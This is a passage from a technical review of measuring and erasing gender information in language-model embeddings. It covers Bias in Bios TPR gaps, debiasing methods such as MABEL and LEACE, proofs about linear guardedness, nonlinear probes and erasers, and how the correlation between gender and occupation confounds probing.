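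The women's figures include job words with a female suffix, such as "verpleegster" (female nurse), which the researchers never paired with male subjects. Without those words, women's accuracy was 60% in mostly female jobs and only 9% in mostly male ones. Converting all the accuracies for unmarked job words into the share that fell on the female side gives a clearer picture:

| Job | Subject is a woman | Subject is a man |
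|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by women | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly done by men | 9% | 7% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman barely changed the job word's vector along this direction. The cut-off can't explain this, because moving it would change both columns together. It could explain part of the overall lean towards male, since the test's formula leaves out the constant b that the classifier learned.

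The experiment measured the vector of one word, though, not the embedding of the whole sentence. An encoder that averages its token vectors would also include the vector of "vrouw", and a probe could probably still read the subject's gender from that.

### MABEL with frozen and fine-tuned encoders

He et al. tested MABEL and several competing methods on Bias in Bios, both with a linear task probe on the frozen encoder and with fine-tuning, which trains the encoder too. One of the competing methods, Context-Debias (2021), trains an encoder to keep the vectors of neutral words from aligning with a gender direction.

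The table gives accuracies in per cent and both gaps in percentage points. (The paper prints the RMS gap as a fraction, which makes it look smaller than the overall gap.)

| Encoder | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: overall gap | Frozen: RMS gap | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: overall gap | Fine-tuned: RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.6 | 1.44 | 20.0 | 84.1 | 1.19 | 14.4 |
| Sent-Debias | 75.6 | 1.45 | 19.5 | 83.6 | 1.18 | 14.4 |
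| Context-Debias | 78.3 | 1.60 | 21.4 | 83.7 | 0.93 | 13.7 |
| FairFil | 74.7 | 1.36 | 22.5 | 83.2 | 0.75 | 14.2 |
| MABEL | 81.0 | 1.01 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 0.60 | 13.2 |
| INLP | 72.4 | 2.26 | 6.9 | 70.5 | not given | 6.7 |

BERT's overall gap is under 1.5 points in both experiments, but its RMS gap is at least 10 times as large. The gaps in individual occupations are evidently large but mostly cancel out. Anyone who saw only the overall gap would think that BERT had little bias to remove.

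The ranking changes between the two experiments, except at the top. MABEL has the smallest overall gap in both, and the smallest RMS gap of the four general-purpose debiasing methods. Context-Debias is worse than ordinary BERT on both measures when frozen and better on both after fine-tuning. FairFil has the largest RMS gap when frozen, but after fine-tuning it is slightly better than BERT and Sent-Debias.

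Fine-tuning also makes the encoders' RMS gaps more similar. Excluding INLP, the gaps range from 15.9 to 22.5 points with frozen encoders and from 13.2 to 14.4 after fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change an encoder's representations considerably, and cite work in which debiased models relearned social biases from the task. The frozen results therefore apply to systems that use the embeddings unchanged, and the fine-tuned results to systems that train the encoder further.

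INLP has the largest overall gap of the frozen encoders, at 2.26 points, but by far the smallest RMS gap. Because its gaps within occupations are small, much of the overall gap could come from one gender working more often in occupations that are easier to identify. INLP also lowered accuracy by about seven points. Its fine-tuning figures come from a different paper, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

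Some of these differences are too small to trust. Over three fine-tuning runs, the overall gap had a standard deviation of 0.41 points for FairFil and 0.17 for Context-Debias, so their order is uncertain. MABEL's lead over BERT on the overall gap is much larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over Context-Debias on the RMS gap is only half a point, while the standard deviation for Context-Debias on that measure was one point. He et al. do not report standard deviations for the frozen encoders.

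Repeated runs also don't capture the error from having a limited test set. He and colleagues' description implies a test set of about 20,650 biographies, which gives a single overall gap a margin of error of about one point. MABEL's gap of 0.60 is therefore compatible with no gap. Comparisons between encoders are more precise because they use the same biographies.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, later reported smaller gaps after fine-tuning for an encoder called CCPA, 0.54 points overall and 12.1 points RMS. They first learn artificial prompts that push the embeddings of gender-swapped sentences apart, and then train the encoder to bring them back together. With CCPA the classifier was more accurate for women (85.95%) than for men (85.41%), while with MABEL it was more accurate for men. The overall gap is an absolute value,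 so it hides this reversal and shows an improvement of 0.06 points, although the signed difference changed by more than a point. Li and colleagues did not test the frozen encoder with a linear probe.

### Small occupations and unequal training data

The RMS gap gives every occupation the same weight, although professors have 84 times as many biographies as rappers in the full dataset. The test set contains a quarter of the 1,406 rapper biographies, or about 350. If one in ten of these were about a woman, the women's TPR would depend on 35 people. With true TPRs of around 60%, the TPR gap for rappers would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

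This noise inflates the RMS gap because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once the gaps are squared. On average, an occupation's squared gap is too high by the square of its standard error. If every standard error were 0.05 and no occupation had a true gap, the RMS gap would still be about 0.05. Removing noise of this size would lower INLP's frozen figure from 0.069 to about 0.048, but BERT's only from 0.200 to 0.194. Noise therefore inflates the RMS gap by the largest proportion for the encoders with the least bias, which makes their improvement look smaller than it is.

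One remedy is the bootstrap. The researcher repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement, separately for each gender and occupation, and recalculates the gaps each time. The spread of the results gives a margin of error. Using the same samples for two encoders also shows how reliable the difference between their gaps is.

A large TPR gap that remains after these checks may still have causes other than the encoder. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles, which changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of them, depending on how the text was represented. Of the female rappers whom the word-presence classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models. The gender markers caused those errors, but gaps also remained after scrubbing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that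 women and men may describe themselves differently or specialise in different areas within an occupation.

Unequal training data can add to the gap between women and men. If most of the surgeons in the training set are men, the task probe learns to recognize surgeons mainly from men's biographies. Retraining the probe on the same frozen embeddings, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, would test this. If the gap closed, the imbalance in the training data would be a better explanation than the encoder.

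### Binary labels and the TRANSCRIPT study

All the gaps so far compare two groups because the gender labels are binary. In Bias in Bios, a transgender woman whose biography uses "she" has the same label as other women, so the results cannot show whether a classifier treats her differently from them.

Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, built TRANSCRIPT, a dataset of 6,172 transcripts of YouTube videos by 168 speakers in five groups: 79 cisgender men, 55 cisgender women, 15 non-binary people, 13 transgender women and 6 transgender men. They cut the transcripts into segments of up to 256 tokens and sampled 6,478 segments from each group. They averaged the token vectors of frozen language models and trained a nonlinear two-layer probe on the averages to predict the speaker's group.

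The measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the probe's answers for a group that are correct). Random guessing would score 0.2. Nearly all the models scored above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7. Scores were lowest for cisgender women and non-binary people, even though every group had the same number of segments.

A group can have a low F1 score even if the probe recognises most of its members. With the best model, DeBERTa-large, the probe often confused cisgender women with cisgender men, and it wrongly labelled segments from every group as non-binary. These false non-binary labels lower the precision for non-binary people, and so their F1 score.

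The groups also have very unequal numbers of speakers, despite having equal numbers of segments. The 6 transgender men contributed an average of about 1,080 segments each, and the 55 cisgender women about 118. Knupleš and colleagues describe a split by segment and mention no grouping by speaker, so the probe may have succeeded partly by recognising voices from its training data, which is much easier with 6 speakers than with 55. Speaker recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because scores were low for non-binary people, with only 15 speakers, but higher for transgender women, with 13.

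Knupleš and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They masked the words that were unusually typical of each speaker, about 14% of all tokens, and repeated the experiment. F1 scores fell by about 0.05, and cisgender women and non-binary people still scored lowest. But masking words leaves sentence structure and other habits of speech in place, so testing on new speakers would be a stronger control. With only six transgender men, such a test would be very imprecise.

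The group labels came from Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit, rather than from the speakers themselves. If 2% of the surgeons in Bias in Bios had the wrong gender label at random, about 11% of those labelled as women would be men, because male surgeons far outnumber female ones. This would shrink the measured TPR gap from 16.5 points to 14.7.

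## Proofs about linear erasure and tests with nonlinear probes

Erasure methods transform finished embeddings so that a classifier can no longer predict gender from them. They succeed against linear classifiers if and only if the average embeddings of women's and men's texts are equal. A single formula can make these averages equal, but a neural network can still predict gender from the transformed embeddings almost perfectly. Methods that also prevent neural networks from predicting gender usually lose more information about occupation.

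### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). With two genders it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Delete the component along w from every embedding x, which leaves x − [(w·x)/(w·w)]w. The classifier now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and delete its direction too. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

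Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds do not undo earlier deletions, and all the deletions combine into a single projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 female-leaning words. After 35 rounds, a linear support vector machine's accuracy in telling them apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Learning the directions from data helped. Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%.

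For BERT they used 300 classifiers and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain the many rounds differently. A support vector machine's direction depends mainly on words near the boundary between the groups. Deleting that direction can leave most of the two groups well separated, so the next classifier can also succeed.

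Their alternative, mean projection, removes the direction between the two group means. On GloVe, one such projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP, so the number of INLP rounds is a poor measure of how many directions contain gender information. The slow decline of the gender probe on CLIP's image embeddings over ten rounds may partly have the same cause. After mean projection on GloVe, a nonlinear classifier still had 81.6% accuracy.

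### R-LACE and LEACE

R-LACE, from 2022, replaces the rounds with a single optimization problem. It looks for a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions and makes the best linear gender classifier as bad as possible:

maximize over P the minimum over w and b of: average loss of the score w·(Px) + b

The R in R-LACE stands for "relaxed". Projections that delete exactly k directions do not form a convex set, which makes the search difficult, so R-LACE searches a convex set that contains them and converts the answer to a true projection at the end.

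LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no search. Let μ be the average embedding, δ the women's mean minus the men's mean, and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. If Σ is invertible, each embedding x becomes

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction in brackets measures how far the text lies towards the women's side, and the formula subtracts δ times this fraction. The fraction is exactly 1 higher at the women's mean than at the men's mean, so the subtraction cancels the difference between the means. Mean projection also cancels it, but LEACE changes the embeddings least, in average squared distance, of all the linear maps (with a constant shift allowed) that do so. This helps explain why LEACE barely affected occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios.

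### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the group means are equal. The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that both means equal μ. A linear probe gives a text the score w·x + b, so its average score is c = w·μ + b for women and for men. If the loss is convex, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing the probe with the constant score c therefore cannot increase the average loss for either gender. This holds for every w and b, so no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant score.

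Now suppose that the means differ. Start a logistic probe at the best constant guess, with w = 0 and a predicted probability equal to the share of women, p. The gradient of the average log loss with respect to w is

p(1 − p)(μ_men − μ_women)

This is not zero, so moving w slightly towards μ_women − μ_men lowers the loss. The probe then beats the constant guess, so the embeddings are not guarded.

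### What equal means leave behind

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the women have an embedding of −1 and half have +1, all the men have 0, and there are as many women as men. Both groups have a mean of zero, so a fitted logistic probe gives everyone a probability of 0.5. But the absolute value of the embedding is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so it identifies gender perfectly.

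Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Labeling everyone above 0.5 a woman is right for all the men and half the women, an accuracy of 75%. Training does not find this rule because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. A probe with the score 2x − 1 has this cut-off, but it gives the women at −1 a probability of only 0.05 of being women. Its average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the constant guess. The guarantee therefore covers convex loss but not accuracy.

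A single outlier can make the gap much larger. If 99 women are at +1, one woman is at −99 and 100 men are at 0, the means are equal again, so the embeddings are linearly guarded. But a cut-off at 0.5 still classifies 99.5% of the people correctly.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues discuss this weakness and propose a second method based on the Tukey median, a centre point that outliers barely move. This method guarantees a minimum number of errors for any linear classifier, but the minimum is low when the vectors have many dimensions. For 7,500 words of each gender and 300-dimensional vectors, it is only about 25 errors among 15,000 words. The Tukey median is also very slow to compute for such vectors, so they recommend the mean in practice.

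Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness to mean that no linear classifier is more accurate than guessing the majority class. With equal numbers of women and men, this requires every flat boundary to have the same share of women as of men on each side. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, that is possible only if the two distributions are identical. The neural network's 85.0% accuracy on GloVe after INLP shows that they were not, so some linear classifier must still have beaten 50%, perhaps by very little, although the trained support vector machine did not find it.

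The same standard becomes lax when the classes are unequal. In Bias in Bios, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. A classifier that picked out a group of surgeons with 40% women would have detected a lot of gender information. But "man" would still be the best guess for everyone in the group, so accuracy would not rise.

### Why the fitting data cannot test LEACE

Suppose a researcher computes the LEACE formula from 3,000 biographies and then trains a linear logistic probe on the same biographies. The formula makes the two group means exactly equal in this sample, and the theorem applies to samples as well as populations. The trained probe must therefore make the same prediction for every biography, regardless of the encoder or sample size, so its chance-level score confirms only that the researcher did the algebra correctly.

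Scoring this probe on new texts does not solve the problem, because a constant prediction is at chance there too. The usual test, which trains the eraser and the new probe on the same training set, needs an extra split for LEACE:

1. Compute the LEACE formula from a first set of texts.
2. Apply it, unchanged, to a second and a third set.
3. Train a new probe on the second set and score it on the third.

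This test can detect errors in the estimated means. If LEACE uses n texts, half of them about women, and the embeddings have d dimensions, the true means of the two groups remain roughly 2√[(d − 1)/n] standard deviations apart after erasure, assuming the groups have the same shape. With 3,000 texts and BERT's 768 dimensions, the distance is about 1.0, and the best linear probe would have an AUC of 0.76 on new texts. With 256,000 texts, about the size of the Bias in Bios training set, the distance is 0.11 and the AUC is 0.53.

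The texts for the new probe should also resemble those that users will encode. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP assumes its training data come from the same distribution as the later data, and LEACE makes the same assumption. If the formula is computed from web biographies, a linear probe could still detect gender in cover letters. Nonlinear probes do not have the circularity problem in this form, because equal means do not force them to be constant.

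### What guardedness implies for later classifiers

Many neural classifiers consist of an encoder followed by one linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues argued in 2020 that if gender is linearly guarded in the input to that layer, the layer cannot use gender in its decisions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed in 2023 that this holds for some classifiers with two classes but can fail with more than two.

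When guardedness covers yes-or-no predictions as well as losses, the answers of a two-class linear classifier cannot help to predict gender. Such a classifier divides the embeddings with one flat boundary. If its answers helped to predict gender, the same boundary would serve as a linear gender classifier, which guardedness rules out.

Equal means alone give a weaker guarantee. They ensure that any linear score, such as a job applicant's suitability score, has the same average for women and men, but decisions based on that score can still differ. In the one-number example, a recruiter who accepted everyone above 0.5 would accept half the women and none of the men.

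A classifier with three or more classes compares several linear scores and picks the highest, so its boundaries can together separate groups that no single flat boundary could. Suppose the scores in the same example are −2x for nurse, 1 for teacher and 2x for surgeon. The classifier labels the women at −1 as nurses, the women at +1 as surgeons, and all the men as teachers. The predicted occupation then reveals the person's gender, although the embeddings were linearly guarded and every score was linear.

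This proves that such a classifier can exist, but whether ordinary training would produce one depends on the data. It would if the women at −1 were nurses, the women at +1 were surgeons and most of the men were teachers. Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so a linear probe's failure to predict gender does not guarantee that a linear occupation classifier ignores gender. Training a gender classifier on the occupation classifier's outputs would test this directly.

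### Neural networks against linear erasers

In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested several erasers on frozen BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios. Their gender probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. They also reported compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. A value near 1 means the probe extracts almost no gender information.

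| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Compression | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 30.8 | 79.9% |
| INLP | 95.8% | 7.8 | 75.7% |
| R-LACE | 98.6% | 13.3 | 79.8% |
| KCE | 97.4% | 11.7 | 78.2% |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 1.7 | 78.8% |

INLP and R-LACE are linear methods. KCE first maps the embeddings into a larger space of nonlinear features, defined by a kernel function, and erases gender linearly there. This blocks classifiers that are linear in those features, but according to Iskander and colleagues, even a classifier that uses the same kernel with different settings can recover the attribute.

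The first three erasers barely worked when judged by accuracy, but they looked somewhat better when judged by compression. After INLP, the code for the gender labels was about four times as long as before. Gender had become harder to extract, but the network could still extract it with a training set of 255,000 biographies. A network trained on a few hundred labelled texts might do much worse.

The results also depend on the encoder. With RoBERTa embeddings, the network predicted gender with 97.3% accuracy before erasure, 81.3% after INLP and 90.9% after R-LACE. In tests of occupation stereotypes in BERT, Kenneweg and colleagues had likewise found that INLP was much more effective against a linear probe than against a nonlinear one.

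IGBP is Iskander and colleagues' own method, a nonlinear version of INLP. In each round it trains a small neural network f to predict gender, with f(x) = 0 at the boundary between "woman" and "man". It then moves every embedding approximately onto that boundary:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the direction in which f increases fastest at x. If f is linear, the shift is the same deletion as in INLP. Because the boundary of a neural network can curve, the direction of the shift can vary from text to text. IGBP lowered occupation accuracy by only about one point, but gender accuracy remained well above both the majority-class baseline of about 54% and the roughly 63% that a classifier could reach from occupation alone.

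Ravfogel and colleagues reported that after INLP on GloVe, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel did no better than chance. Iskander and colleagues used the same kind of classifier on the same training and test data and got 94.4%. Neither paper explains the difference, but this classifier is sensitive to its settings, especially the kernel width. A poorly chosen width could make it fail even when the gender information is still there.

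### Nonlinear erasers and their costs

Women and men have the same mean embedding exactly when gender has zero covariance with every coordinate of the embedding. A nonlinear eraser has to make gender's covariance with functions of the embedding zero as well. In the one-number example, with women coded as 1 and men as 0, gender has zero covariance with x but a covariance of 0.25 with x².

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) sums squared covariances of this kind over a large family of smooth functions. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if gender and the embedding are independent, in which case no classifier can do better than a constant guess.

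Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimize this quantity in rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. Train an encoder whose output has a low HSIC with gender and a high HSIC with the original embedding. If occupation labels are available, a third term rewards dependence on occupation.
2. Find functions of the output that have zero covariance with gender and align well with the information to be kept. Use them as the input to the next round.

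The last traces of gender information take the longest to remove. On frozen BERT embeddings, without occupation labels, lowering gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took about 22 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

Akbari and colleagues also used a stricter test. They trained ten gender probes (three neural networks and seven RBF support vector machines with different settings) on each set of erased embeddings and reported the highest accuracy. By this measure, accuracy was still about eight points above chance after applying the best earlier method they tested on frozen BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios.

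The researchers had good reason to use ten probes. In one experiment with a simpler eraser, the neural networks performed at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached around 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that they had earlier failed to learn information that was present.

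The next table compares erasers on frozen BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that spread out the embeddings within each gender. LEOPARD matches the two genders' distributions after a projection, here to 150 dimensions. The conditional autoencoder, from Simai and colleagues, rebuilds the original embedding from the erased one plus the gender label. The figures in the last three rows are approximate.

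| Eraser | Gender probe | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | neural network | 98.6% | 79.8% | 0.2 |
| FaRM | neural network | 58.8% | 55.6% | 24.4 |
| KRaM | neural network | 56.4% | 51.4% | 28.6 |
| LEOPARD | neural network | 55.9% | 65.5% | 14.5 |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | network with five hidden layers | 56% | 56% | 24 |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | network with five hidden layers | 56% | 61% | 19 |
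| Conditional autoencoder | network with five hidden layers | 56% | 74% | 6 |

The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The difference between LEACE and the methods below it is much too large to come from the choice of probe.

Description length ranks the methods differently from accuracy. Encoding the gender labels took 2.7 kilobits with the original embeddings, 192 with LEOPARD at 150 dimensions, 212 with KRaM and 237 with FaRM. FaRM hides gender best by this measure, although the final probe predicted gender more accurately from its embeddings than from those of KRaM or LEOPARD at 150 dimensions. When LEOPARD kept only 10 dimensions, the probe reached the same accuracy as with FaRM, 58.8%, but the labels took only 193 kilobits, so gender was slower to learn from FaRM's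 embeddings. Whether description length or final accuracy matters more depends on how many labelled texts a future user is likely to have.

Simai and colleagues use HSIC to remove gender, as Obliviator does, but they object to using it to preserve other information. A high HSIC with the original embedding can reflect how well the output fits the chosen kernel rather than how much information it retains. They instead measure retention directly, by how accurately a decoder can rebuild the embedding. This difference probably explains much of their method's 18-point advantage in occupation accuracy over Obliviator without occupation labels.

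They also tried to predict gender from their embeddings with other kinds of classifier. A four-layer network was right 55.6% of the time, an RBF support vector machine 54.3%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts, 56.8%. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time. These results make it unlikely that the first probe had merely failed to train.

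Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best balance of gender and occupation accuracy, so a typical run would look slightly worse. Their proof of perfect erasure applies to embeddings that are exactly independent of gender, which training may not achieve. They tested independence directly only for race, on two collections of tweets. Tests on 1,000 tweets never detected remaining dependence, but with 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 tests detected it on one collection and 10 of 20 on the other.

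*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) first predicts each text's gender and then applies a transformation specific to that gender, chosen so that both groups end up with the same bell-shaped distribution. On Bias in Bios, a neural probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell to about the majority-class baseline, and occupation accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 70.2%. When the method predicts a text's gender wrongly, it applies the wrong transformation, so the two distributions cannot match perfectly.

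It is still unclear how much occupation accuracy has to be lost. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss with embeddings from DeepSeek, a much larger language model, when Obliviator could use occupation labels. They infer that the loss reflects how a model entangles gender with occupation, and not necessarily a fact about the world. Simai and colleagues report a larger loss for Obliviator on the same model. Occupation accuracy fell from 84.8% before erasure to at most about 70%, with gender accuracy near 57%. Their own method kept occupation accuracy at 76.3%.

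### Choosing between linear and nonlinear tests

The main argument for linear tests is that many systems apply a linear classifier to fixed embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for this setting and said that it does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. If a company controls both the encoder and the classifier, and the classifier will stay linear, an attack with a large neural network tests for a threat that the company can rule out. Requiring the embeddings to withstand that attack could lower occupation accuracy by 6 to 29 points on the figures above, while LEACE barely lowers it.

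Linear probes also need less training data. With only a few hundred texts, a nonlinear probe may miss remaining gender information and make an eraser look better than it is.

These arguments are not convincing once other people can use the embeddings. A developer who publishes an encoder or sells access to its embeddings cannot know which classifiers users will train. A small neural network can recover gender after LEACE, and training one takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

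Even for a linear system, a linear gender probe on the embeddings only partly substitutes for testing the system itself, because a classifier with several classes can reveal gender information that the probe did not detect. The developer can easily check the system's actual outputs. For published embeddings, the better standard is to train several kinds of nonlinear probe, vary their settings, and report the most successful one, as Akbari and colleagues did. A chance-level result still covers only the probes tried, but it is much less likely to occur by accident.

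## When gender is correlated with the task label

A gender probe can score well above chance on embeddings that encode no information about gender beyond what a person's occupation implies. Most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, so an embedding that identifies the occupation also helps predict gender. Conversely, a probe trained on all the texts can score at chance even when gender is easy to predict among the nurses alone and among the surgeons alone.

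### What occupation alone reveals about gender

Suppose a corpus contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses. Someone who knows only the occupations can give every nurse a score of 1 and every surgeon a score of 0, and use this as a gender score. For a random woman and a random man, there are three possibilities:

- She is a nurse and he is a surgeon, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Her score is higher, so the ranking is right.
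- They have the same occupation, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Their scores are tied, which counts as half right.
- She is a surgeon and he is a nurse, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The ranking is wrong.

The AUC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula for two task labels:

AUC = 1/2 + |β|/2, where β = P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)

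If the embeddings reveal nothing about gender beyond occupation, no gender classifier, linear or not, can beat the baseline AUC of 0.75, because the embedding is then only a noisy copy of the occupation label. An AUC clearly above 0.75 would therefore show that the embeddings contain further gender information, while an AUC of 0.75 or less could come from occupation alone.

The occupation-only baseline can be high in real data. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, used only the surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios. About 90% of the women and 13% of the men in their test set are nurses, so occupation alone predicts gender with an AUC of 0.88. Gender and occupation are much less correlated across all 28 occupations, where knowing a person's occupation raises the accuracy of the best guess of their gender only from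 about 54% to 63%.

This explanation does not apply to the above-chance scores reported by De-Arteaga and colleagues or by Elazar and Goldberg, who balanced women and men within each task label.

### Why a probe uses occupation when gender is enough

A probe might be expected to ignore occupation if the embeddings also contain gender itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it often will not. Their lemma applies to a max-margin probe, which chooses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training text. It makes these assumptions:

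- The encoder is frozen, and its embeddings are centred at zero and divide neatly into gender features and task features.
- The gender features alone separate women's texts from men's with a flat boundary.
- Among the texts nearest to the boundary of the best gender-only probe, the task features also separate women from men.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the task features, even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

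The reason is geometric. Suppose each embedding consists of a gender number g and an occupation number o:

| Group | g | o |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | −1 |
| Female surgeons | 3 | −1 |
| Male nurses | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only g classifies every text correctly, and the texts nearest its boundary, those of the female nurses and male surgeons, are at a distance of 1. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ towards occupation, that distance becomes cos θ + sin θ. For a small tilt, the cosine falls by about θ²/2 while the sine rises by about θ, so the distance grows. The other two groups move closer to the boundary, but they start farther away. The best tilt is 45 degrees, where all four groups are at a distance of 1.41 and the probe weights occupation as heavily as gender.

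The third assumption is plausible when gender and occupation are correlated. If there are few female surgeons and few male nurses, the texts nearest the boundary are likely to be about male surgeons and female nurses. The assumption would fail if every text had a counterpart with the same o and the opposite g, because tilting the boundary would always bring one text in each pair closer to it.

The lemma does not specify how much weight the task features get, and that weight could be tiny. It also applies only indirectly to ordinary logistic probes. On separable data, these probes approach the max-margin solution if training continues indefinitely, but most researchers stop earlier or penalize large weights.

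### How removal methods inherit the error

INLP deletes the direction that a gender probe uses. If that direction is tilted, deleting it removes some occupation information and leaves some gender information. In the example, deleting the 45-degree direction turns the occupation number into (o − g)/2.

An occupation classifier that used only o, with positive values meaning "nurse", would ignore gender before the debiasing but depend on it afterwards. A female nurse with g = 2 and o = 1 now has an occupation number of −0.5, so the classifier labels her a surgeon. For a male nurse with g = −3 and o = 1, the number is now 2, so he keeps his label.

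Later rounds cannot repair this, because each remaining number mixes gender with occupation. In this example, a second round would delete everything left. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that each round that removes a new direction shrinks the embeddings, and that enough rounds can destroy all the task information.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Suppose the encoder must reduce g and o to a single number for the occupation classifier. The ideal encoder discards g, but Kumar and colleagues prove that another encoder keeps a little of g, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy, and separates the occupations by a wider margin. Under further assumptions, including that gender and occupation labels agree for the texts hardest to classify by occupation, this encoder scores better on the training objective than the ideal one. The adversary's accuracy therefore does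 not indicate which of the two encoders training has produced.

### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of how much a task classifier relies on an attribute such as gender. It uses the people who go against the correlation, here male nurses and female surgeons. A classifier that relies on gender should do badly on this minority group:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on the minority group) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority group)|

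The researcher trains the clean classifier on texts about only one gender, so that gender cannot help it predict occupation. If the clean classifier labels 80% of the minority group correctly and the tested classifier labels 60% correctly, the score is 0.25. The same formula works for a gender probe. In that case, the researcher trains the clean probe on texts about people in one occupation, and a high score means that the tested probe relies on occupation.

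The score is easy to compute but indirect. A classifier for only one gender is trained on fewer texts and may miss patterns specific to the other, which would make it a weaker baseline. Kumar and colleagues checked the score on artificial sentences in which they could change the attribute directly and measure the change in the classifier's predictions. The two measures correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. This agreement is encouraging, although the reported p-value of 0.04 for the lower correlation implies only about six data points.

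### Experiments on clean classifiers

The main experiments used RoBERTa, and each paired a task with an attribute. In one, the task was to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words. Another used tweets from the 436 users in Elazar and Goldberg's study. The task was again to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the attribute was gender. In a third, the task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, and the attribute was race. Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of texts in which the two labels agree. With balanced classes, κ = 0.5 means no correlation.

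They began with clean task classifiers. For the gender experiment, they trained RoBERTa and the classifier only on women's tweets, so gender could not help predict the label, and removing gender information should not have harmed the classifier. They then froze RoBERTa and the classifier and ran INLP on tweets by women and men.

The classifiers still worked when κ was 0.5, but with every higher value, accuracy fell to chance level (50%) on the contradiction task and to below 60% on both tweet tasks. Before the first deletion, the gender probes' accuracy was about 50% when κ was 0.5 and rose with κ, so they were evidently predicting gender from the task features. INLP then deleted those features, which explains the drop in task accuracy.

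INLP's usual safeguard is to stop when task accuracy starts to drop. In the artificial sentences, the task was to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. With κ = 0.8, task accuracy dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so stopping at that point would have made the classifier rely more on sentence length.

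Kumar and colleagues also retrained the classifier after each round and saw a similar drop. This matters because a frozen classifier will suffer from almost any change to its input, whereas a real user would retrain it. But on the full Bias in Bios collection, Iskander and colleagues found that INLP lowered occupation accuracy only from 79.9% to 75.7%. Occupation and gender are less strongly linked overall in that collection, which probably explains much of the difference, so the collapse is best seen as a risk when the correlation is strong.

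The claim that the clean tweet embeddings contained no gender information is also weaker than it looks. The probes made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Elazar and Goldberg had recovered gender with 60.1% accuracy from an encoder trained on the same task, so a better-trained probe might have found gender information here too.

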